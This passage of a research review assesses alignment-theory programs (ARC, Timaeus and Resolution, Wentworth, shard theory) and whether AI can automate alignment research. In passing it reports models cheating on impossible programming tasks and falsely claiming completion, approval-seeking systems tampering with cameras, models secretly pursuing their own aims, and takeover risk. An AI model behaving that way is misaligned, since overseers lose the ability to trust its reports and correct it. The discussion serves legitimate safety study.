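Natural abstractions leave the same choice open. Wentworth's plan to retarget a network's search requires a concept to use as the goal. A network that understands people well may have one concept for what a user asks for, another for what the user would approve of, and a third for what the user would want after careful thought. Natural latents might help researchers find all three, but not choose among them. The choice matters because a system that aims for approval has a reason to tamper with the cameras.

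If researchers learned how rewards produce values, they could use this knowledge to instil honesty, but a government could use it just as well to instil loyalty to itself. Shard theory's main thought experiment makes diamonds the goal, so it doesn't address which values to instil. Turner hopes that the rewards need to be only mostly right. That would make the trainers' work easier, but they would still have to decide what to reward.

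A company using RLHF also has to choose a goal, since it must decide whose preferences to use and what to tell the raters. Having to choose a goal is therefore no reason to prefer methods without a theory. A good theory might improve the choice, because developers could predict the results of several goals before training a model on any of them.

### Whether better theory speeds up capabilities

Developers could also use a better theory to build more powerful models sooner. Nate Soares raised this concern about interpretability in 2023. He supported the research, but urged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance AI capabilities.

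Singular learning theory and ARC's work could both help companies make models more capable as well as safer. If singular learning theory showed when training data have the most influence, that would help a company make a model better at programming as well as more honest. ARC's estimators could estimate a model's average loss on ordinary tasks, not only its chance of causing a catastrophe. If they did so with less compute than running the model on examples, companies would have a commercial reason to train with them.

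Resolution says it will publish openly and quickly by default, "subject to dual-use review", a check on whether others could misuse the work. It doesn't explain in its launch announcement what would fail the review. Deciding could be difficult, because Resolution also hopes to improve post-training, the later stages of a model's training, which companies use to teach skills as well as good behaviour.

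Deep learning theory has made large models cheaper to develop in at least one clear case. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI used a theory of very wide networks to choose training settings on a small model and transfer them to a much larger one. That theory did not come from alignment research, and nobody seems to have documented a similar case for any of the four programs.

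Experiments so far give little sign that these methods improve capabilities. Training on ARC's estimates was slightly less efficient than ordinary SGD, and patterning took a lot of computation without making the reward model better in every respect. But these results are reassuring mainly because the methods don't yet work well enough for companies to want them. Companies would be much more tempted by a theory that gave them precise control over a leading model. Its effect on capabilities would depend on how soon they could have made the same improvements by trial and error.

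## Forecasts, self-assessments and changes of course since 2022

Developers can improve a model by trial and error in weeks, so a theory program is worth more the sooner it produces something they can use. Researchers in the four programs have been forecasting their own progress since 2021, and enough time has passed to check many of their forecasts. Wentworth and Timaeus set dates for several of their goals, while ARC and the founders of shard theory rarely did. Publishing dates makes a group's failures easier to find, so a group with more missed dates on record didn't necessarily do worse.

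### ARC's narrower test

ARC started with the problem of getting a model to report information it has, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault, when its outputs could mislead people. In 2022 it stopped looking for ways to train a model to answer such questions honestly and turned to mechanistic anomaly detection for the same problem. This method required heuristic explanations, which became ARC's main subject.

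In January 2024 ARC paused a hiring round for its theory team, expecting to reopen it later. That spring Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The research continued without him, and by 2025 ARC was hiring again.

In 2025, ARC began measuring its progress by whether its estimators could beat random sampling. Christiano and colleagues had listed six properties of a good estimator in 2022, but researchers could have worked on those for years without learning whether an estimator was good enough to use. ARC says it had "no particular benchmark" before 2025. Researchers can use an experiment or a proof to check whether an estimator beats random sampling, and the comparison bears directly on estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe. The new benchmark also let them divide the work into smaller questions, such as how to estimate the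 average output of a network in which only the second layer is trained. A researcher who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022 wrote that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen there.

The published work partly supports this insider's impression. In 2025 ARC hoped to publish its results on random networks within months, and the paper by Wu and colleagues appeared in 2026. Progress on trained networks has been slower.

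ARC narrowed its test of progress much more than its ambition, since the matching sampling principle still covers every architecture and training method. One milestone would be a method for random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. Interesting structure can arise by chance far more easily in these networks than in those ARC has handled so far, and ARC thinks such a method might be major progress towards the full conjecture.

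Christiano returned as executive director in the summer of 2026, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano plans to spend most of his first six months on the research agenda, which he divides into two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and were able to explain them by hand, and Christiano hopes that gradient descent could likewise find explanations for the much more complicated behaviour it finds.

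Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. To do so, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data. It would then have to use the explanations to answer questions about a model's behaviour that sampling cannot answer, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will lower the risk of an AI takeover by around a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers that exceptionally good for one project, because several equally promising gambles could together reduce the risk a great deal.

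Christiano also says that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because its bet is now specific enough to refute. Outsiders can therefore look for signs of failure from early to mid-2027. But he doesn't name a result that would count as failure, and ARC could respond to a disappointing year by narrowing its goal again.

In 2016 he published his best guess at what transformative AI would look like, and he thinks it describes the AI of 2026 well. But he now believes he put too much weight on inventing new alignment methods and too little on scientific understanding.

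### Timaeus and the phase transitions

Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and a budget of $145,000. Its founders said the strongest criticism they knew of was that nobody had shown how common phase transitions were, or whether they were a good target for alignment research. Finding out was one of their top priorities. They also promised that by the end of their first round of research they would have arrangements for handling the risk of their findings speeding up AI capabilities.

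About four months later, Timaeus (2024) judged that its research had "significantly reduced" two uncertainties: whether SLT was useful for deep learning at all, and whether structure in networks forms in phase transitions. It cited the LLC estimates for deep linear networks and the hidden stages it had found in the training of two small transformers.

The second verdict included a large concession that the stages, though consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense, were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. The researchers therefore began to call them "developmental stages", a term from biology. They predicted that enough of the important structure would form in such stages, but not all structure. This narrowed the founding claim in a way that matters for safety, because a sudden change is a much clearer warning than a slow one to someone monitoring a training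 run.

At that point Timaeus had six people, enough money to last until October, and salaries well below the norm in AI safety. It set itself several goals for 2024:

- It would report by the middle of the year on whether automated circuit discovery was feasible.
- It would analyse GPT-2 by the end of the year, if it could get enough computing power.
- It would publish an outline of two new research directions within months. One concerned how a network's internal structures determine its response to unfamiliar inputs, which Timaeus hoped would lead to tools for mechanistic anomaly detection. The other concerned which programs networks tend to learn, and might help explain why a system seeks power.

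The results were mixed. Timaeus did not mention GPT-2 in its review of 2024, although it had run its measurements on models larger than any version of it. It now expected new techniques for circuit discovery in 2025. Baker and colleagues identified a circuit that year, but only a known one in a very small model. The position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues set out a broader agenda in early 2025, about a year after Timaeus had promised an outline.

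Looking back on 2024, Timaeus concluded that it had verified basic predictions of SLT and removed its main worries about scaling. The claim about scaling was only partly right, because Timaeus had shown that the measurements were computationally feasible in large models but not that they were accurate.

By then Timaeus had eight employees and around $2.5 million for 2025. Its goals had also grown. It planned to finish its two projects with the UK AI Security Institute by April and to extend its techniques to models with tens or possibly hundreds of billions of parameters. It also aimed to demonstrate "concrete safety improvements for current frontier models" within 6 to 12 months, for example by predicting how easily a given model could be jailbroken.

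There is little sign that it achieved this last goal. When Timaeus's leaders helped found a new organisation in June 2026, they wrote that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected deep learning at frontier scale. The nearest result was the attempt by Wang and colleagues to reduce a reward model's bias towards style. It came more than a year and a half after the promise and did not involve a frontier model. The founders don't mention the two joint projects in their launch announcement, but they give their experience of working together as a main reason for the merger.

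The new organisation combined Timaeus with part of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Its founders first called it Sequent. According to the organisation, they renamed it Resolution two weeks later, after learning that a friend's company had launched as Sequent a month before them. The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, the theorem on which Watanabe built his theory.

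This changed the SLT researchers' strategy as well as their employer. SLT is now one of several approaches, alongside debate, game theory and possibly heuristic arguments, and Resolution says that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture". Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the institute, leads the organisation, and a handful of research directors under him will have substantial freedom to run their own areas.

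The merger solved the shortage of money. Resolution initially hoped to raise $100–150 million. Later in 2026, it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. Resolution says the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. The total is 64 times what Timaeus had for 2025.

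Resolution's clearest target is to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028. Its research goals are harder to grade. It will use the grant either to make progress towards well-founded confidence in alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Either would be valuable, but if Resolution can count both as results, it needs another way to tell when a line of research has failed.

### Wentworth's yearly updates

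Wentworth's program is the easiest to follow because he has written about his plan around the end of every year since 2021. In *The Plan*, the first of these essays, he gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment in time. His median forecast was 10 to 15 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He expected alignment research to have a workable paradigm, meaning a general roadmap and a set of tools, within about five years.

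His nearest goal was to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers could then apply them to neural networks while he worked on other problems. He also said that if AGI seemed only 18 to 24 months away, he would stop developing the theory and build something with whatever he had.

A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth wrote that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague had tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world made of cells. A more limited method had worked well in a network that generates images. He had also spent more time than planned on training new researchers and attending conferences, and regretted accepting nearly every invitation.

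Even so, he had become slightly more optimistic. He said his private estimate in 2021 had been eight years, about three for the core theory and five to make it work in practice, and he thought the first year had gone at least as well as that estimate assumed. Theory had advanced faster than he expected and practice more slowly. He noted that this pattern can be a sign that a theory is becoming detached from reality, but the difference was too small to worry him yet.

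He should perhaps have worried more, because one of the advances he reported, a proof about the mathematical form of natural abstractions, appears to be the same proof that critics called wrong in 2023. His next step was to build algorithms on it.

Wentworth also changed his target in 2022. He had planned to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He kept that as a long-term aim, but now thought the first AGI might need a different target, such as corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction from people. Researchers would have to look inside an AI to see which targets its concepts could express. He explains in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* that this barely affected his work because he chooses problems that stand in the way of many plans, and understanding abstraction is still one of them. This is a sensible way to choose problems under uncertainty,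 but it makes the research hard to judge by the plan, since the plan can change completely without counting against the research.

In 2022, Wentworth gave a 40% chance that within one or two years most alignment research would focus on decoding the internal language of neural networks. This did not happen. When Christiano described the field in 2026, he put the large majority of its work into three groups: shaping how models generalise, preventing malicious behaviour and detecting misalignment. Decoding networks was only part of this work. Events given a 40% chance should fail to happen more often than not, so the miss is weak evidence about Wentworth's judgement, but he had counted such agreement among researchers as a reason for optimism about the paradigm.

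In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he hoped for a "grand theorem" that would connect natural abstractions in the world with particular structures in a trained network. He had mainly studied the abstractions in the world. For the structures in networks, he thought SLT had the right conceptual picture and that the people working on it were going in the right direction, so his program now depended partly on theirs. He gave a roughly 10% chance that developers could align AI simply by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appeared.

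In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth reported that natural latents had basically solved the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics, its poor handling of approximation. He turned to putting the theory into practice, which would ultimately mean building a product and learning from its users. But he and Lorell estimated that year that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel on track.

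By then he had two forecasts for AI. He guessed that the excitement about new reasoning models was overblown, in which case AI able to improve itself was about ten years away and interest in AI would probably collapse within a year or so. If he was wrong about the excitement, such AI was two to three years away. Interest in AI had not collapsed by October 2026. On the shorter timeline, he would have reached the point for changing strategy by mid-2026 at the latest.

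At the end of 2025, however, Wentworth and Lorell were mainly doing exploratory theory. They described natural latents as a major foothold and said they were looking for the next one without knowing what it would be like. They considered how networks represent natural abstractions "wide open". Under the private estimate from 2021, the core theory should have been finished around the end of 2024, so it was at least a year late, and there was no new date for finishing it.

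Readers of that update disagreed about how much progress the two had made. One thought it was small compared with Wentworth's earlier estimates, and accused him of jumping from a few examples to a general theory. Another doubted that any single theory of concepts was close, because concepts depend on so many different parts of a mind. Both were commenting informally, and neither found an error in the 2025 theorem. But the program still has not produced the abstraction thermometer that was its original purpose.

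Wentworth's five-year deadline for a paradigm falls in December 2026, when his next update is due. He had left open whether other researchers would adopt it, so he could still claim success with a theory that only he and Lorell use. Even that looks unlikely, given how much they said was missing a year before the deadline.

### What became of shard theory

Shard theory's founders set no date for being able to predict a system's values from its training, and *Shard Theory: An Overview* expressed doubt from the start that the attempt would succeed.

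Turner's work moved from explaining values to changing behaviour. The maze experiments led to activation steering, and he later joined Google DeepMind. In 2024 he and colleagues published gradient routing, a training method in which developers choose which part of a network each example can change. Developers can confine a dangerous skill to one part and later remove the skill by deleting that part. Because they choose where the skill forms, they don't need a theory to predict it, as shard theory might have done.

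Pope turned to the debate about how dangerous AI is. In 2023 he and Nora Belrose argued that AI would be easy to control, partly because developers can inspect and adjust everything inside a network. They compared this with the way the brain's reward system shapes people's values, so the argument was still partly based on shard theory.

Neither of them seems to have published a formal assessment of the original goal or a full explanation of why they moved on. They probably did so partly because steering gave quick, measurable results, while the theory still had no definition of a shard precise enough to test. Turner has continued to reassess individual claims, as he did in 2025 with his argument about reward-seeking.

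### Promises and outcomes

In the table, "narrowed" means researchers replaced a goal with a more limited one, and "postponed" means they kept it but moved or removed the date. "Dropped" means they stopped pursuing it, whether or not they said so. Where nobody has announced the outcome, the last column gives the evidence for it.

| Goal or forecast | Set | Due | Outcome | Who judged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
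| ARC: detect unfamiliar mechanisms in a model | 2022 | No date | Postponed until ARC can find explanations | Christiano |
| ARC: build a general heuristic estimator | 2022 | No date | Narrowed in 2025 to competing with random sampling | ARC |
| ARC: publish its results on random networks | 2025 | Within months | Met in 2026 | The published paper |
| ARC: find out if its central bet is failing | Summer 2026 | Early to mid-2027 | Pending | |
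| Timaeus: show that structure forms in phase transitions | October 2023 | No date | Narrowed to enough structure forming in stages, which may be slow | Timaeus |
| Timaeus: analyse GPT-2 | Early 2024 | End of 2024 | Apparently dropped, though it measured larger models | Its review of 2024 |
| Timaeus: assess automated circuit discovery | Early 2024 | Mid-2024 | Postponed to 2025, then partly met in a small model | Timaeus; Baker and colleagues |
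| Timaeus: improve the safety of frontier models | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Missed | Implied by Resolution |
| Resolution: raise $100–150 million | June 2026 | No date | Met, with $108 million guaranteed | Resolution |
| Resolution: employ 40 to 80 people | June 2026 | Mid-2028 | Pending | |
| Wentworth: algorithms that find natural abstractions | 2021 | Mid-2022 | Missed and postponed | *The Plan − 2022 Update* |
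| Wentworth: aim the first AGI at human values | 2021 | No date | Postponed in 2022 in favour of easier targets | *The Plan − 2022 Update* |
| Wentworth: finish the core theory | 2021 | End of 2024 | Postponed, with no new date | Wentworth and Lorell's account of 2025 |
| Wentworth: a workable paradigm for alignment | 2021 | End of 2026 | Pending, but unlikely | |
| Wentworth: 40% chance that most of the field works on decoding networks | 2022 | End of 2024 | Did not happen | Christiano's description of the field |
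| Shard theory: predict values from training | 2022 | No date | Apparently dropped | The founders' later work |
| Turner: simple steering will work in much larger models | 2023 | No date | Met for behaviour, unproven for values | Turner, for behaviour |

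## Whether theory can arrive in time with AI doing much of the work

Wentworth's core theory was still unfinished at the end of 2025, and ARC can't yet turn the structure of a trained network into usable advice for an estimator. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. The slower of Wentworth's two 2024 forecasts was that AI able to improve itself would arrive around 2034. Researchers working at their usual pace might be ready by then, but they would almost certainly be too late if superintelligence arrives as soon as Resolution thinks it may. The programs therefore depend heavily on how much of the research AI can do.

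### Why theory might suit automation

AI agents can already improve a model's score on a benchmark, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed with ten kinds of misbehaviour. But the score can rise without the model becoming any safer. Resolution argues that theory offers an extra way to catch such false progress. Researchers build a theory to explain some experiments, use it to make a prediction, and test the prediction in new experiments. A bad idea can fail because a proof doesn't work or because the prediction is wrong.

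Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, 50 of them right, and a check passes every right idea but also a tenth of the wrong ones. One check would leave 95 wrong ideas alongside the 50 right ones, and a second, independent check would leave only about 10 wrong ones. A small group of people could then supervise many agents, because most of the ideas that reached them would be worth their time. Resolution's slogan is that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but it doesn't treat a proof as conclusive, since its theorems will describe simplified models and an experiment can always add confidence.

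Resolution thinks AI became able to do much of the work only recently. Coding agents have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025, and in 2026 leading models began to settle open questions in mathematics. Resolution wants models to do informal mathematics, run experiments and check one another's work, preferably with a checker from a different model family. People would decide which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Resolution says models don't yet make these choices as well as the best human researchers, and it plans to collect data on how experts make them so that models can learn. At first, it expects people and models to build up a body of work together, much as programmers work with coding agents, rather than have models work through a list of problems alone.

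ARC's researchers also rely heavily on AI assistance, and ARC is hiring an engineer to build better tools and secure access to models and computing power. Much of ARC's work suits automation because a computer can measure whether an estimator beats random sampling. Christiano still worries that AI systems may keep producing conceptual research that looks good but isn't, which would leave people as the bottleneck.

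### AI in research mathematics

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing papers that solved them, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

Ten months later OpenAI released ten results on problems that had each been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments and says that people helped write the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not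 say how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It estimates very roughly that an average result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, a theory program could afford thousands of attempts at its own conjectures, and a low success rate would matter little if a computer could discard the failures.

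Most of these results still lack independent verification. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that paper, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

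Lean confirms that a complete proof establishes a statement written in code, but people still have to check that the code means what mathematicians meant by the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the 372 problems. The worry is realistic, because after OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September, a Cambridge team found that its Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the code probably does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

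A later case went better. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

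This is good evidence for Resolution's argument, because five people could check what a proof claimed to prove and accept it on that basis, even though it was too long for them to follow. But experts had already written an official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, and most of what alignment researchers want to prove has no such statement.

### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers a computer can't check. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use. The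 researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

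The agents' main weakness was judgement. Each began with its most ambitious idea, dropped it after a small test and ended up with a weaker one. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and, when they didn't help, concluded that no internal signal would.

The agents also had AI reviewers, and their own reviewing tool rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision. The AI reviews found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This is a problem for the argument about filters, because discarding bad ideas doesn't supply good ones. Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just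 as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The companies have since released stronger models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one study. Opus 4.8 did badly without a benchmark to improve, but it did very well with one, as the model behind the automated researchers that beat human ideas on seven alignment failures. So far, automation seems to have helped experiments that aim to improve a metric more than open-ended research, which is the opposite of what Resolution needs.

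### A warning from Resolution's own founders

Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research, co-wrote a detailed warning about automated alignment research before the organisation launched. Jacob Pfau, another founder, was also a co-author. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that such research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Their argument goes as follows:

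1. Before releasing a new model, developers need to estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing its own aims. The estimate has to be accurate as well as low.
2. Nobody can measure this directly. Someone has to judge what indirect evidence, such as an honesty test, implies about the model, and then combine many pieces of evidence that share assumptions.
3. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks, so the estimate will contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI systems do the research.
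4. Errors in AI research are likely to be harder to find. Training AI systems to win human approval leaves the mistakes that people tend to miss. AI systems may also make mistakes no human would make, use arguments people can't follow, and produce more work than people can review. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. In alignment, a developer might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.
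6. AI systems therefore have to do these tasks well the first time. Training them on human ratings won't achieve this, because the ratings are unreliable on exactly these tasks.

The shared assumptions in step 2 can greatly increase the chance that many results are wrong together. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, and are wrong only when it is false, the chance is 30%. Resolution's two checks have the same problem. If a proof and an experiment both rely on the same bad definition, the second check may remove none of the wrong ideas that passed the first.

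Step 4 has the least direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite models that cheat on impossible programming tasks or falsely claim to have finished them, but people caught those cases. Bowkis and colleagues don't compare how many errors go undetected in human and AI alignment research, and such errors would be hard to count.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to train AI systems on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, which requires a way to predict how models generalise. They list learning theory as one possible source of such predictions. Resolution would then be using automated researchers to develop a theory it needs in order to trust them. This could still work if it starts with results that people can check and hands over harder judgements gradually. The other solution is scalable oversight, but Bowkis and colleagues say that existing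 methods such as debate don't have a good way to combine uncertain judgements that share assumptions.

Resolution accepts much of this and is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are honest. Its best reply is that theory contains more work that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues themselves cite proving a mathematical result as a task with clear criteria for success.

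Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about empirical alignment research. He thinks a lot of it resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, while some other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. Both views are reasonable because theoretical research includes very different tasks. A proof is easier to check than most experiments, but it can be harder to tell whether the theorem was worth proving.

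### Definitions are harder to check than theorems

A proof checker can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't detect when a definition fails to capture what people meant, which is the only way a definition can be wrong. Resolution itself suggests that the hardest part of mathematics "may be choosing good definitions".

ARC's matching sampling principle still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so an AI system asked to prove the principle could choose a flawed one. It might define a mechanistic method as one that uses no random numbers, which would include some methods that ARC counts as sampling. A proof about such a method could pass every check in Lean without explaining anything about how networks work. ARC's researchers would spot this flaw immediately, but they might miss a subtler one.

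The table compares what proofs or measurements can check in each program with what people still have to decide.

| Program | What a proof or measurement can check | What someone has to decide first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SLT and developmental interpretability | Exact learning coefficients; how often training reaches each solution | Which internal structures would count as deceptive |
| Heuristic explanations | Whether an estimator beats sampling | What "mechanistic" means; what counts as a catastrophe |
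| Natural abstractions | Whether a variable satisfies mediation and redundancy | Whether those conditions capture the concepts people use |
| Shard theory | Whether a course of training produces the predicted behaviour | What a shard is |

ARC and the SLT researchers have the most work that AI could speed up now, because they already have conjectures and numerical tests. Wentworth and Lorell say they don't know what their next major idea will look like, so they have little to give a system that is good at proving statements it is given. Shard theory has almost nothing for AI to prove until someone defines a shard.

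Experiments can test a definition indirectly. If theorems about the learning coefficient keep predicting what trained networks do, that is a good reason to think Watanabe defined something useful. Definitions of deception or catastrophe are harder to test this way, because the most important cases involve models more capable than any that exist, and a developer can't safely release such a model to check whether a definition holds up.

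### What to look for by 2028

Resolution's approach would succeed most clearly if an AI system proposed a new definition or conjecture that led to a surprising prediction about trained networks, and an independent group confirmed that prediction. For ARC, the clearest success could be an automatically discovered estimator that beats sampling on networks with every layer trained. Someone could also repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with unpublished questions from alignment theory. If the original researchers accepted the agents' papers, that would be strong evidence that AI can do more than prove statements people give it.

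If by late 2028 AI systems have instead proved hundreds of theorems about random networks and toy models, but ARC still has no example of turning a trained network's structure into advice, the bottleneck was probably choosing the right questions. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test of their warning, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. If the second team missed most of the errors, Resolution would have good reason to slow its automation. If it found nearly all of them, the case for automating theory would be much stronger, though only for the kinds of error the first team planted.
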